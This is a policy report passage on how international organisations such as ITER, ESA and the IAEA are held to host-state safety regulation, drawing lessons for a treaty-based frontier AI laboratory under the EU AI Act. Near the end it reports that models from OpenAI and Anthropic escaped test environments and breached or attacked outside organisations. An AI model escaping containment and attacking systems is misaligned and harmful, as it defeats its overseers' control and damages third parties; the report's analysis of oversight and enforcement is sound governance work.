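ITER applied for the exemption in March 2025, and ASNR granted it 13 months later with conditions. Within a year, ITER must list the safety requirements for each part of the vessel. It must base them on recognised technical standards and pay an approved outside body to check manufacture, installation and repairs. At least 12 months before the first experiments, it must also submit a detailed plan for inspecting the vessel in service. Slides published by the CEA's *Rendez-vous d’affaires & opportunités de marchés* (2026) describe defending those inspection methods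 before ASNR as the next challenge.

ITER's Council welcomed the exemption in June because it would save time and money, according to an ITER press release (2026). Assembly is also going faster than planned. In July, ITER installed the sixth of the nine sectors, with its magnets and thermal shield, almost six months early, according to another ITER release (2026).

Some of the issues from 2022 remain open. In its April decision, ASNR told ITER to include the new safety requirements for the vessel in the answers it will submit under the 2013 hold point for tokamak assembly. ITER was therefore still working through that hold point while it lowered sectors into the pit.

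### If ITER refused to obey

*Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (Bois, 2025) lists ASNR's usual tools as decisions, binding requirements, inspections and, if necessary, sanctions. ITER's immunities make sanctions the hardest of these to use. The headquarters agreement gives the organisation the usual immunity from lawsuits and seizure, and also protects it from any "provisional" measure of constraint by officials or courts.

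ASNR could perhaps fine ITER, since ITER has promised to obey French nuclear law, but France could not force it to pay. France would need a waiver of immunity to prosecute ITER or its staff for their official work. The Council decides on waivers unanimously, so a single member could block one, even if one of that member's own manufacturers had supplied the faulty part at issue.

ITER's advance consent to inspections strengthens the inspectors' position. If they find a fault, that consent lasts until both sides agree that ITER has corrected it. A director-general who locked the inspectors out would breach the headquarters agreement. But the agreement does not expressly allow the police to force their way in, and ITER would surely object that its premises were inviolable.

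If ITER ignored an emergency order to suspend its installations, the French authorities would again face its immunity from constraint.

ASNR's power therefore comes mainly from its ability to withhold permission. ITER needs ASNR's agreement to pass each hold point, and a director-general who went ahead without it would breach the organisation's founding treaty. The members would have to defend that breach in public while relying on France for the site.

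France could also act against people and companies that have no immunity. About 6,000 people worked on the site in 2025, and ITER directly employed only 1,311 of them. Contractors' staff remain subject to ordinary French law, so a welding company that ignored a refusal by the regulator might face penalties even though ITER did not. ITER would struggle to assemble a reactor without such companies.

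France can also exert control through imports. The headquarters agreement exempts ITER from most import bans, but not from those based on the safety laws covered by Article 14. France could therefore lawfully stop a delivery of tritium, which ITER needs for its main experiments.

ITER can use the French courts more freely than France can use them against ITER. ITER can challenge ASNR's decision on the vacuum vessel before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, but France cannot sue ITER unless the organisation waives its immunity.

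This kind of leverage works on a construction project that needs permits, contractors and deliveries for decades. An AI laboratory that already had its chips and electricity could finish a training run without any of them, so its treaty would need an express power to stop the run and a way to enforce it.

### What the members gained and gave up

Under Article 14, the members did not have to create a regulator. ASN already had procedures, inspectors and access to technical experts, and it could compare ITER's work with that of other nuclear operators. It also proved willing to obstruct a project that its own government had worked hard to bring to France. At CERN, scientists used an experimental area for years while the regulators were still reviewing its safety file. At ITER, the regulator has to agree before nuclear experiments start, so the same should not happen there.

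In return, the members accepted a law that France can change without them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, ASN ordered ITER to reassess its safety. France then added a more extreme level of earthquake to its nuclear rules, and ITER's failure to model it was one reason for the 2022 refusal. The members had signed the treaty in 2006 and could escape such changes only through an amendment ratified by all seven.

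They also accepted how France classifies fusion. Britain regulates fusion machines much like other uses of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry. A British site might have spared ITER years of work under pressure-equipment rules that suited its vessel poorly, but British regulators might also have asked fewer questions about the slab.

Design changes are particularly expensive when seven partners are making the parts. More than half of the blocks that support the reactor's inner wall were already finished when ITER switched the wall to tungsten, so ITER has to adjust the thickness of the new wall panels to fit them. Every change to a safety requirement also has to reach the domestic agencies and their suppliers, and ITER has to check that they follow it.

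Accepting the host state's regulator was probably worth it for ITER. The slab and the faulty sectors were real problems that would have been much harder to fix once the machine was finished and radioactive. An AI consortium could expect a similar benefit only if its host had a regulator able to find comparable faults in a model. Its members should therefore compare the candidate hosts' AI laws and regulators before choosing a site, while they can still ask for improvements in return for placing the laboratory there.

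## Making the organisation its own safety authority: ESA

Unlike ITER, where the French nuclear authority oversees the whole plant, ESA has no single safety regulator, and the decision-maker depends on the activity. ESA's director-general makes the final decision on how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable when one of the agency's satellites is due to fall back to Earth. The French state decides whether a rocket carrying a satellite may launch from French Guiana.

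| Activity | Who writes the safety rules | Who decides in a particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites that ESA operates, including their re-entry | ESA | ESA's director-general |
| Satellites that ESA helps to develop but others operate | ESA for the design; national law, where it exists, for operations | ESA's director-general for the design; the operator and its national authority for operations |
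| Launches from French Guiana | France | The French minister for space, after technical checks by the French space agency, CNES |
| ESA's offices elsewhere in France | France, with limited means of enforcement | ESA, in cooperation with French authorities |

### ESA's own rules for satellites

Dead satellites and pieces of old rockets can stay in orbit for decades and hit working satellites. Large objects that fall back to Earth do not always burn up completely. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise space activities, but some have no law for doing so. ESA controls many of its satellites from Germany, which had not met this obligation in early 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *EU Space Act Update*. A national regulator was therefore not an obvious alternative to ESA's own rules.

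ESA rewrote those rules in 2023. In *Lessons Learnt from the First 18 Months of ESA's New Space Debris*, Letizia, Ventura and colleagues describe how two working groups, with more than 50 experts from across the agency, consulted industry in workshops and prepared a policy and a set of technical requirements in eight months. The director-general signed the policy. The requirements generally give a satellite in low orbit five years to come down after its mission, compared with 25 under the older international standard. They also cover orbits around the Moon and the effect of bright satellites on astronomy.

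The policy applies to satellites and launches that ESA buys, to its contributions to other organisations' missions, and to the satellites it operates. ESA was due to operate the satellite in 48 percent of the cases its safety office reviewed in 2024. In the rest, ESA could require a design that made safe operation possible, but it could only advise the future operator on how to fly the satellite.

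A project that cannot meet a requirement needs a waiver. The policy of ESA (2023) sets out four steps:

1. The director in charge of the project sends a request to the head of ESA's Independent Safety Office.
2. The head of that office convenes a panel of independent experts to analyse it.
3. The Space Debris Mitigation Assessment Board, which the same person chairs, considers the analysis and makes a recommendation.
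4. The director-general decides.

So a project's managers cannot assess or approve their own request. But, as at CERN, the director-general also has to deliver the programme, and a refusal could delay a mission by years. Letizia and colleagues, who work in the safety office, write that the process deliberately allows for programme concerns as well as technical ones. The board asks whether a mission has done as much as it can within its budget and launch date, whereas an outside regulator might ask whether it should fly at all.

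### One satellite coming down

ESA's threshold for an uncontrolled re-entry is a casualty risk of 1 in 10,000, where casualty risk is the expected number of people whom falling debris would kill or seriously injure. To estimate it, engineers simulate which parts would survive the heat. For each surviving part they calculate a casualty area, which is the area around its landing point in which it would hit a person. They then add these areas together and multiply the total by the average number of people per square metre beneath the orbit.

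Suppose a satellite's surviving parts have a combined casualty area of 10 square metres. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre of its surface, oceans included, or 0.000016 per square metre. The casualty risk is then 10 × 0.000016 = 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,250, which is too high. A real calculation would use the population under the satellite's path, but the method is the same.

The project team could replace a titanium fuel tank with one that melts more easily. If that cut the casualty area to six square metres, the risk would fall to just under 1 in 10,000. Otherwise the team could give the satellite enough fuel to steer into an empty stretch of ocean, which would add cost and weight, or ask for a waiver.

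ESA's highest risk class includes satellites that exceed the threshold and some that would stay in crowded orbits for too long. A third of the low-orbit satellites ESA reviewed in 2024 were in that class. A few missions well into development failed even the older standard, particularly its casualty limit, and some at an early stage could not fully show that they would meet it.

ESA has also taken precautions with satellites designed long before these rules. In September 2024 it brought down Salsa, one of four Cluster satellites that had studied the Earth's magnetic field since 2000, over a remote part of the South Pacific. The project team told the board about the plan. Letizia and colleagues give no casualty estimate for Salsa, and they do not name the missions that did not meet the limit or say by how much. An outsider cannot use their account to repeat the calculation above for a real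 satellite or find out whether the director-general granted a waiver.

### How strict ESA is with itself

The new policy applied immediately to every mission, including those already flying. ESA then relaxed it in practice by letting missions past their preliminary design review keep the design rules they had already agreed to. Redesigning a nearly finished satellite would have been very expensive, and the safety office would otherwise have had to process many waivers of little value. The compromise was sensible, and a national regulator might well have made it too, but ESA made it alone, as both rule-maker and operator.

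In the first 18 months, no project submitted the required assessment of how bright its satellite would look from the ground. Projects argued that ESA had supplied neither a method nor software, although published methods existed. Some also put off calculating collision risk because the work seemed complicated, so the safety office wrote scripts to do it for them. The office also ran training sessions, one for more than 250 people. This kind of help probably improves compliance more than a fine would, but projects were still able to ignore a requirement for a year and a half without any reported penalty.

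The results are still fairly good. ESA judged that 59 percent of the missions it reviewed in 2024 were closely aligned with the new requirements, as were all of the few missions planned for launch after 2030. The wider scope also brought in projects whose debris plans had never been independently assessed. The board met five times in that period.

ESA published the policy, but the policy does not require it to publish waivers. ESA's safety office must compile periodic reports on how the agency is applying the rules, but does not have to send them to the member states. The inspector general, who checks compliance, and the director of technology, engineering and quality, who evaluates the policy itself, also work for ESA. The policy expires in November 2027, so its review is due by early February, and the member states could use the review to ask for an outside evaluator.

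### Launches from French Guiana

A failed launch can drop burning fuel and wreckage on a town within seconds. France regulates this hazard under its Space Operations Act of 2008. Anyone launching from French territory, whatever their nationality, needs authorisation from the minister responsible for space. CNES checks that the rocket and the procedures meet French technical regulations. Officials can inspect the operator and order safety measures, including after the launch. The fine for launching without permission is €200,000, which is tiny compared with the price of a launch, so the power to refuse permission matters much more.

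The president of CNES also has special police powers at the launch site on behalf of the state. During a flight, CNES safety officers track the rocket and can destroy it if it leaves its permitted corridor. They follow limits set before the launch and do not need to consult the rocket's owner or ESA. In December 2022, they destroyed a Vega-C rocket that had lost thrust and gone off course.

An AI laboratory could borrow this arrangement. Before a training run, an outside authority would agree limits with the laboratory, for example on how well the model can break into computer systems. An officer of that authority would watch the results and pause the run if the model crossed a limit. Choosing the limits would be the hard part, because a model's abilities are far more difficult to measure than a rocket's position.

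French law applies mostly to the companies that carry out launches, which have none of ESA's immunities. France relied on treaties to cover ESA's own conduct. In its headquarters agreement with France, published by the Assemblée nationale, ESA undertakes to respect French safety and security law at the space centre and to allow its application there. The second promise matters more because it commits ESA in advance to let France enforce the law, whereas New York could not enforce its law at the UN.

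The headquarters agreement leaves most of the detail to a separate agreement on the launch site, which covers 2023 to 2035 and replaces one from December 2008. That agreement governs the use and protection of ESA's sites there, and access to them. ESA's general inviolability in France applies without prejudice to the launch-site agreement, so that agreement prevails if the two conflict.

CNES has interests in the launches it supervises. It helps develop European rockets, works for ESA at the launch site and represents France in ESA's affairs. Until 2016 it also owned about a third of Arianespace, the company that sold most of the launches. Even so, it has a strong reason to be strict, because the people under the flight path live in France and France may be internationally liable for damage elsewhere.

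### Safety at ESA's other French sites

Away from the launch site, France has much less control. ESA may build what it considers necessary on its own land, as long as it follows the applicable law. It must cooperate with the French authorities, including on public health and labour inspection, but the director-general considers each request to enter "without prejudice" to ESA's interests.

France also promises to try not to hinder ESA's activities. If it has to take a decision that might interfere with them, it must first consult ESA through a joint committee. The foreign ministry chairs this committee, whose other members come from ESA, the finance and research ministries, CNES and the city of Paris. The clause makes no exception for urgent decisions and reserves no seat for a safety regulator.

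These terms are tolerable for an office building in Paris, where the worst likely accident is a fire, but a drafter should not copy them for a building where people train frontier models. ESA's treaties offer a better pattern, in which the host has stronger powers at the one site with a serious hazard. An AI laboratory could likewise keep its offices inviolable while giving the host's regulator full access to the data centre.

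### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Commission's draft Space Act of June 2025 would add another layer of regulation, with common EU rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact. That draft applied directly to international organisations and made them liable to fines of up to twice the profit gained, or the loss avoided, by breaking the rules. If those amounts could not be calculated, the limit was 2 percent of worldwide turnover. Member states' contributions fund most of ESA's work, so it is unclear what either limit would have meant for it.

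Governments soon moved away from this idea. In November 2025 the Danish presidency was considering making the law's effect on such organisations depend on international agreements, according to the Council of the EU. The Council's later progress report, *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), describes the compromise as of May. Specific obligations would apply to an organisation like ESA only through an agreement with the EU, and the law would respect the organisation's inviolability. The country where a launch takes place would issue the launch certificate, so France would certify launches from French Guiana.

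The European Parliament's proposal of March 2026 also made the law depend on an agreement, according to Gleiss Lutz. Both versions nevertheless kept a duty to register and hold an electronic certificate before supplying space data or services in the EU. This would give the EU some influence over ESA without sending anyone onto its premises, although the May text exempts data for research and education. The Parliament's text still listed international organisations among those the Commission could fine. The Commission might be unable to collect such a fine, as with a French fine on ITER.

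The act is not yet law. In May 2026 the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for a deal in the second half of the year (Agence Europe, *Member states note progress on space act*). The Parliament's industry committee backed the plans in November (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026), but governments then rejected a third rewrite (SatNews, *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, 2026). Both the Council and the Parliament want the rules to apply only three years after the act takes effect, so ESA would have until about 2030 even if they agreed soon. After its own Council met in October, ESA (2026) called for a clear division of responsibilities with the EU and no duplication.

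An AI consortium should expect the same pattern. A law written for companies may leave out treaty organisations, or cover them but set penalties that nobody can collect. The founders could address this by agreeing in the treaty to follow a named law and its later amendments, as ITER did with French nuclear law.

### The Atomic Energy Agency's internal regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes the nuclear safety standards that many countries use and also runs laboratories. Its site at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, has eight laboratories working in fields such as food, farming and health, and two that analyse samples for nuclear inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. A regulator on the IAEA's own staff oversees radiation safety there and at its laboratories in Vienna and Monaco. The regulator also covers the IAEA's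 part in work the agency carries out, organises or contracts in member states.

Austria keeps some control over safety alongside this regulator. Under the 1957 headquarters agreement, Austria can apply its fire and sanitary rules despite the IAEA's special status, and the two sides must agree on safeguards for hazardous laboratories. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1990), in force since August 1985, applies this requirement to Seibersdorf. Technical agreements set out the safeguards, based on Austrian law and international standards, and either side can have them amended when the law changes.

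The IAEA inspects the laboratories itself, and Austrian experts may take part. Austria can demand a joint inspection at any time. If the IAEA cannot control an incident that puts people or property in grave and imminent danger, Austrian officials may enter and take the necessary measures, and they consult the IAEA as soon as possible. They do not have to leave when asked, unlike officials who enter an ESA site in France in an emergency. Austrian law governs liability for nuclear damage.

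An AI laboratory could adapt this model fairly easily. It would base its own safety rules on the host's law, and the host could call an inspection without waiting for an annual programme. The model's weakness is that the IAEA has to agree to each technical safeguard, so Austria cannot impose a stricter one alone.

In autumn 2024 the IAEA had its internal regulator reviewed for the first time, through a service that normally examines national regulators. The team had two IAEA staff members and ten senior regulators from ten countries, with an Austrian observer. Over ten days they interviewed staff and watched an inspection at a laboratory for insect pest control. The IAEA reported that the team found the system well established.

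But the reviewers recommended that the regulator finalise its procedures for authorising work, develop an inspection programme and formally adopt a process for making regulations. They wanted the IAEA to check whether the regulator had enough money and staff, and to consider formal arrangements to protect its independence. They also suggested that the IAEA rate radiation events at its headquarters laboratories on the INES scale and report those at level 2 or above to member states.

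These are basic parts of a regulator's work, and the organisation still finishing them advises the rest of the world on how to do them. The gaps may have done little harm, since the laboratories handle much less radioactive material than a power station. But they suggest how easily an internal regulator can go without formal rules when everyone involved has the same employer. The director-general requested the review voluntarily, and the member states might never have heard about the gaps otherwise.

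### Making self-regulation credible

The best argument for self-regulation is expertise. ESA's engineers know its satellites and develop the software that predicts where debris will go. They also finished new rules in eight months, while EU governments were still arguing over the Space Act almost 18 months after the Commission proposed it. At a frontier AI laboratory, the staff would probably understand a new model's risks months before any government did.

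Being its own safety authority also helps ESA treat its members equally. ESA applies the same debris rules to a mission whichever country leads it. If each host regulated the work on its own territory, an Italian-built satellite flown from Germany might face different rules from those applied to a French one, and a host could favour its own industry.

However, the people who approve an exception also want the mission to succeed. ESA's policy itself aims at both reducing debris and "preserving the competitiveness of Member States' industry". The pressure to approve exceptions would be greater in an AI laboratory. Debris threatens ESA's own satellites, so the agency benefits directly from strict rules, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people with no connection to the laboratory.

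Founders who still want the laboratory to regulate itself should first settle whom its safety head reports to. At ESA, the board's recommendation goes to the director-general, who can reject it without explaining why to the member states. An AI laboratory's council could instead appoint the safety head for a fixed term, hear from them without the director present, and require a large majority to dismiss them. The council would still want the model, but it would learn of any disagreement between the safety head and the director before the training run finished.

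The safety head also needs the power to stop work. Neither ESA's safety office nor its debris board has this power under the policy, and the published findings on the IAEA do not show whether its regulator can close a laboratory against the director-general's wishes. The treaty could let the safety head pause a training run for two weeks on their own authority, and only the council could restart it sooner. This would give the director good reason to settle any doubts before training began.

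Outside audits should follow a fixed timetable, so that a director cannot avoid them by not requesting them. The IAEA's review is a reasonable model, except that an AI laboratory's own staff should not sit on the audit team. Auditors would need to choose which training runs they examine and run their own tests on the models.

Publication would probably be the least burdensome option. The laboratory could publish every waiver within 30 days, stating the rule waived, the reason and any conditions, but omitting details that would help someone steal or misuse the model. ESA could do the same for waivers of its casualty limit, using a short table of missions and estimated risks.

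Even with all of this, the members would still rely on people the laboratory pays. It would be safer to give an outside body the decision on the most dangerous step, as ESA does when CNES controls a launch. The laboratory could write its own rules for everyday research, while an outside regulator decided whether it could start its largest training runs or release the resulting models.

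## Checking which AI regulators could act today

An outside regulator can make decisions like these only if a law gives it the power. Suppose a consortium spends six months training a frontier model, uses it inside the laboratory for another three, and then releases it. Under the law of late 2026, the European Commission would have considerable power over the release but probably little over the training. California's rules apply earlier in this process but carry weaker penalties. No AI authority in Britain or Switzerland could order the laboratory to stop at any stage.

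Those answers are for an ordinary company. A treaty organisation's immunities make each of these powers harder to use.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give businesses more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment barely changed the duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks well and which other companies can build into their products.

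The duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A treaty organisation, an EDIC and a company all fit this definition, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for the model.

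The market condition is harder to apply. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". A consortium that gave the weights only to its member governments, for use in tax offices and hospitals, could argue that this was not a commercial activity. Licensing the model to even one bank would make that argument much weaker.

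Smuha (2025) calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", which explains why so much depends on whether a product is put on the market. A toymaker can build a dangerous prototype as long as it doesn't sell it, but a frontier model can do harm before anyone sells it, for example if a thief copies the weights.

### Defence, research and work before release

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If the laboratory's members gave the same model to their armies and their tax offices, the civilian use would still be covered. The exclusion mentions only systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not the models inside them. But the Act leaves EU member states' powers over national security intact, even when they entrust national security work to another body. The laboratory's members could therefore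 try to take it outside the Act by calling the whole project a matter of national security. A clause limiting the laboratory to civilian work, like the one in CERN's Convention, would make that difficult.

A second exclusion covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that only plans experiments for universities might qualify, but not if companies can also license it. The European Future AI Initiative describes itself as a research laboratory, but that would not exempt a model that businesses use.

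The largest gap in the Act is its exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. The Act would therefore give the Commission little basis for intervening during the six months of training. It still covers testing "in real world conditions", but whether that includes an accident during a laboratory test is now in dispute.

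The law is least clear about the three months of internal use. Under the Act, a provider can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use, so the laboratory may have done this if it built an agent from its new model and set it to write code for the next one. But most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, which do not include writing research code. One of the Act's recitals also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market, unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

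The Act would still apply if the model were published openly. Open release exempts a provider from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

### International organisations under Article 2(4)

Article 2(4) of the Act exempts international organisations when they use AI systems under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, if they adequately protect people's rights. The exemption covers organisations "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1", the paragraph that lists providers and users.

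This wording implies that some international organisations fall within the Act's scope, since the exemption would otherwise have no purpose. On that reading, a treaty organisation that sold a model in the EU would be a provider like any other.

The inference is reasonable, but Article 2(4) does not bring any organisation within the Act, and the legislators may have had in mind only bodies that exchange police data. The same sentence covers the public authorities of non-EU countries, and few lawyers would conclude from it that the Commission can fine a foreign ministry. EU courts also try to interpret legislation consistently with international law, including the law on immunities.

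In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether competition law applied to Eurocontrol, an international air traffic organisation, after an airline refused to pay the route charges that Eurocontrol collected for its member states. The Court looked at what Eurocontrol did, rather than treating international organisations as automatically beyond the reach of EU law. It found that collecting the charges was part of a public task, not an economic activity.

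A court that took a similar approach to an AI laboratory would probably treat one that sold access to companies as a provider, and would be less sure about one that served only its members' public services. The better view is that the Act applies to a treaty organisation that markets its model in the EU. But Article 2(4) does not waive immunity, so it is still unclear whether anyone can enforce the Act against such an organisation.

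### How data-protection regulators handle immunity

Data-protection authorities have dealt with the same conflict for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules on sending personal data to international organisations, many of which have immunity. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, accepted in its 2019 guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope that the regulation does not override an international organisation's immunities. However, a company subject to the GDPR must still comply with it when exchanging data with such an organisation.

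For example, the Spanish regulator could not search a laboratory with legal immunity, but it could stop a Spanish hospital from sending patient records there. Under the Board's 2020 guidelines on transfers between public bodies, an organisation that cannot accept the authority of local courts can offer people another remedy, such as binding arbitration.

The Commission took a more cooperative approach to the European Patent Organisation, a treaty organisation based in Munich. In July 2025 the Commission recognised that the organisation's own rules protect personal data essentially as well as EU law does, so European bodies can send data there without further safeguards. This resembles CERN's homologation, except that the Patent Organisation gets easier access to data in return for having good rules.

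Regulators in this field have therefore respected immunity and exerted influence through what the organisation needs from outside. The AI Act makes this approach harder because it has no procedure for recognising an organisation's safety rules as equivalent to its own. A laboratory could still sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

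### How much computing triggers the strictest duties

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Judging by the computing time promised to the European Future AI Initiative, a publicly funded laboratory could soon pass that threshold.

Suppose each chip used for the planned 100 million GPU hours a year performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible average for a recent AI chip running well below its peak speed. The yearly total is then:

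100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations = 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations

If the laboratory used a whole year's allocation on one model, it would use about 14 times the limit. It would reach the limit with about 7 percent of the allocation, which the roughly 11,400 chips supplying it could deliver in about 25 days of continuous running. A full year would exceed the limit even with chips ten times slower. For comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

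The initiative will probably divide its hours among many projects, and some projects may stay below the limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The provider of a model above the limit may try to show that the model is an exception.

Once the stricter duties apply, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

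The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. A laboratory planning such a large run would know before training started that the model would meet the condition. But it could argue that, because of the exclusion for development, it need not notify the Commission until release. A consortium's founders could avoid this argument by promising to notify a regulator before every run expected to exceed 10²⁵ operations.

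### What the Commission could enforce

The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

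These powers go well beyond those of CERN's regulators. But they depend on the provider opening its systems, which can be slow even when the company has no immunity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests from the EU. The enforcement powers had not yet taken effect then, but a company that blocks an evaluation can now be fined for the obstruction alone.

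A treaty organisation whose agreement used ESA's wording on archives could refuse the same demand, and the Commission would have to ask for its consent.

Fines would be difficult to collect. Under the EU's treaties, the Commission has to enforce unpaid fines through national procedures, so it would need a bailiff in the host state, and immunity from execution would prevent the bailiff from seizing the laboratory's assets. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a laboratory funded by its members had no turnover in the usual sense, the limit would be €15 million, which is 1.5 percent of a €1 billion budget, and the taxpayers who had funded the laboratory would pay it.

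Market restrictions are more promising, because they take effect outside the laboratory. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. A treaty organisation could ignore the order, but a European company would find it hard to justify building a product on a model that the Commission had banned. The ban would not affect copies inside the laboratory.

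The Commission could also put pressure on the host. If France gave a new laboratory immunities that prevented the Commission from applying the AI Act, the Commission could argue that France had breached its duties as an EU member and take it to the Court of Justice. EU law gives some protection to treaties a country concluded before 1958 or before it joined the EU, but a new AI treaty would not qualify. The case could last years, so the threat of one would be more useful during negotiations, when France could still tell its partners that EU law limited what it could offer.

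Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before they place a model on the EU market, so a laboratory in Switzerland would need one but a laboratory in France would not. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign and inform the Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. The representative would normally have no immunity, so regulators could find it easier to get documents from the laboratory in Switzerland than from the one in France.

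If the laboratory were an EU joint undertaking, the European Data Protection Supervisor would oversee the AI systems it used, because the Act makes the Supervisor responsible for EU bodies. The Commission would remain responsible for the model itself.

### When an immune body builds a model with a company

CERN's agreement with Mistral, signed on 15 October 2026, shows how hard it can be to identify the provider. It is a statement of intent to build a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. CERN wants a single model to reconstruct collisions, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. Separate algorithms currently do much of the reconstruction. The partners have disclosed no timeline or budget, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026).

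The Act's main duties probably would not apply to this model. It may do many tasks, but they all concern particle physics, so it is unlikely to count as general-purpose. If only researchers used it, the research exclusion could also cover it. But both partners have said their models could later be used in other sciences.

If the same partnership built a frontier model and Mistral released it under its own name, Mistral would be the provider, and the Commission could evaluate the model and fine the company. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, according to Tech Policy Press.

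If CERN released the model under its name, CERN would be the provider even if Mistral's engineers had done all the training, because the definition includes a body that has others develop a model for it. CERN would then owe the safety duties but have immunity, and Mistral, which would know most about the model's weaknesses, would not be a provider. If both names appeared on the release, a regulator could reasonably treat both as providers, but the Act does not explain how they would share the duties.

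CERN's announcement does not name an owner or publisher for the physics model. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the work should serve the whole physics community "and be shared". The omission seems harmless for a model that identifies particles. But the partners could release a frontier model under the immune body's name, which would leave the Commission unable to fine its provider.

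A consortium's founders could close this loophole by requiring every release in the EU to come from a named company that has no immunity and accepts the provider's duties. The company would need real access to the training records to understand the model it was responsible for, and the power to refuse a release.

### Models that entered outside systems during tests

In 2026 the exclusion for testing became a practical problem. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

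In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that these were its first regulatory move under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies its own requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape from.

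Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's account of a Bloomberg report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute over how far the EU AI Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not police ordinary tests, but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

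The Act's text gives this intuitive comparison only modest support. A model reaches the market when someone supplies it in the course of business, and no one supplied OpenAI's agent to Hugging Face. The rule on real-world testing does not fit well either. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and an escape is closer to the opposite of that.

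The Commission has a better argument based on the duty to assess systemic risks, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the EU market, so the Commission can at least argue that they are providers with continuing duties.

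A consortium still training its first model could resist regulators more easily, because it would have nothing on the market and could deny being a provider. If its agent broke into a hospital's computers in Poland, Polish police could investigate under ordinary hacking laws, which have no exception for AI research. But they would have to show who was criminally responsible, and a treaty organisation could refuse to hand over its logs.

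Regulators might not even hear about such a breach. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. An immune laboratory might not publish anything if its member governments feared embarrassment.

If founders want their treaty to adopt the AI Act, as ITER's treaty adopted French nuclear law, the treaty should state that the duties to assess risk, report incidents and protect the model begin when training begins. A promise simply to follow the Act would also bring in its exclusion for testing.

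### The United States

No US federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. In 2024, Belfield described reporting duties that then applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed them.

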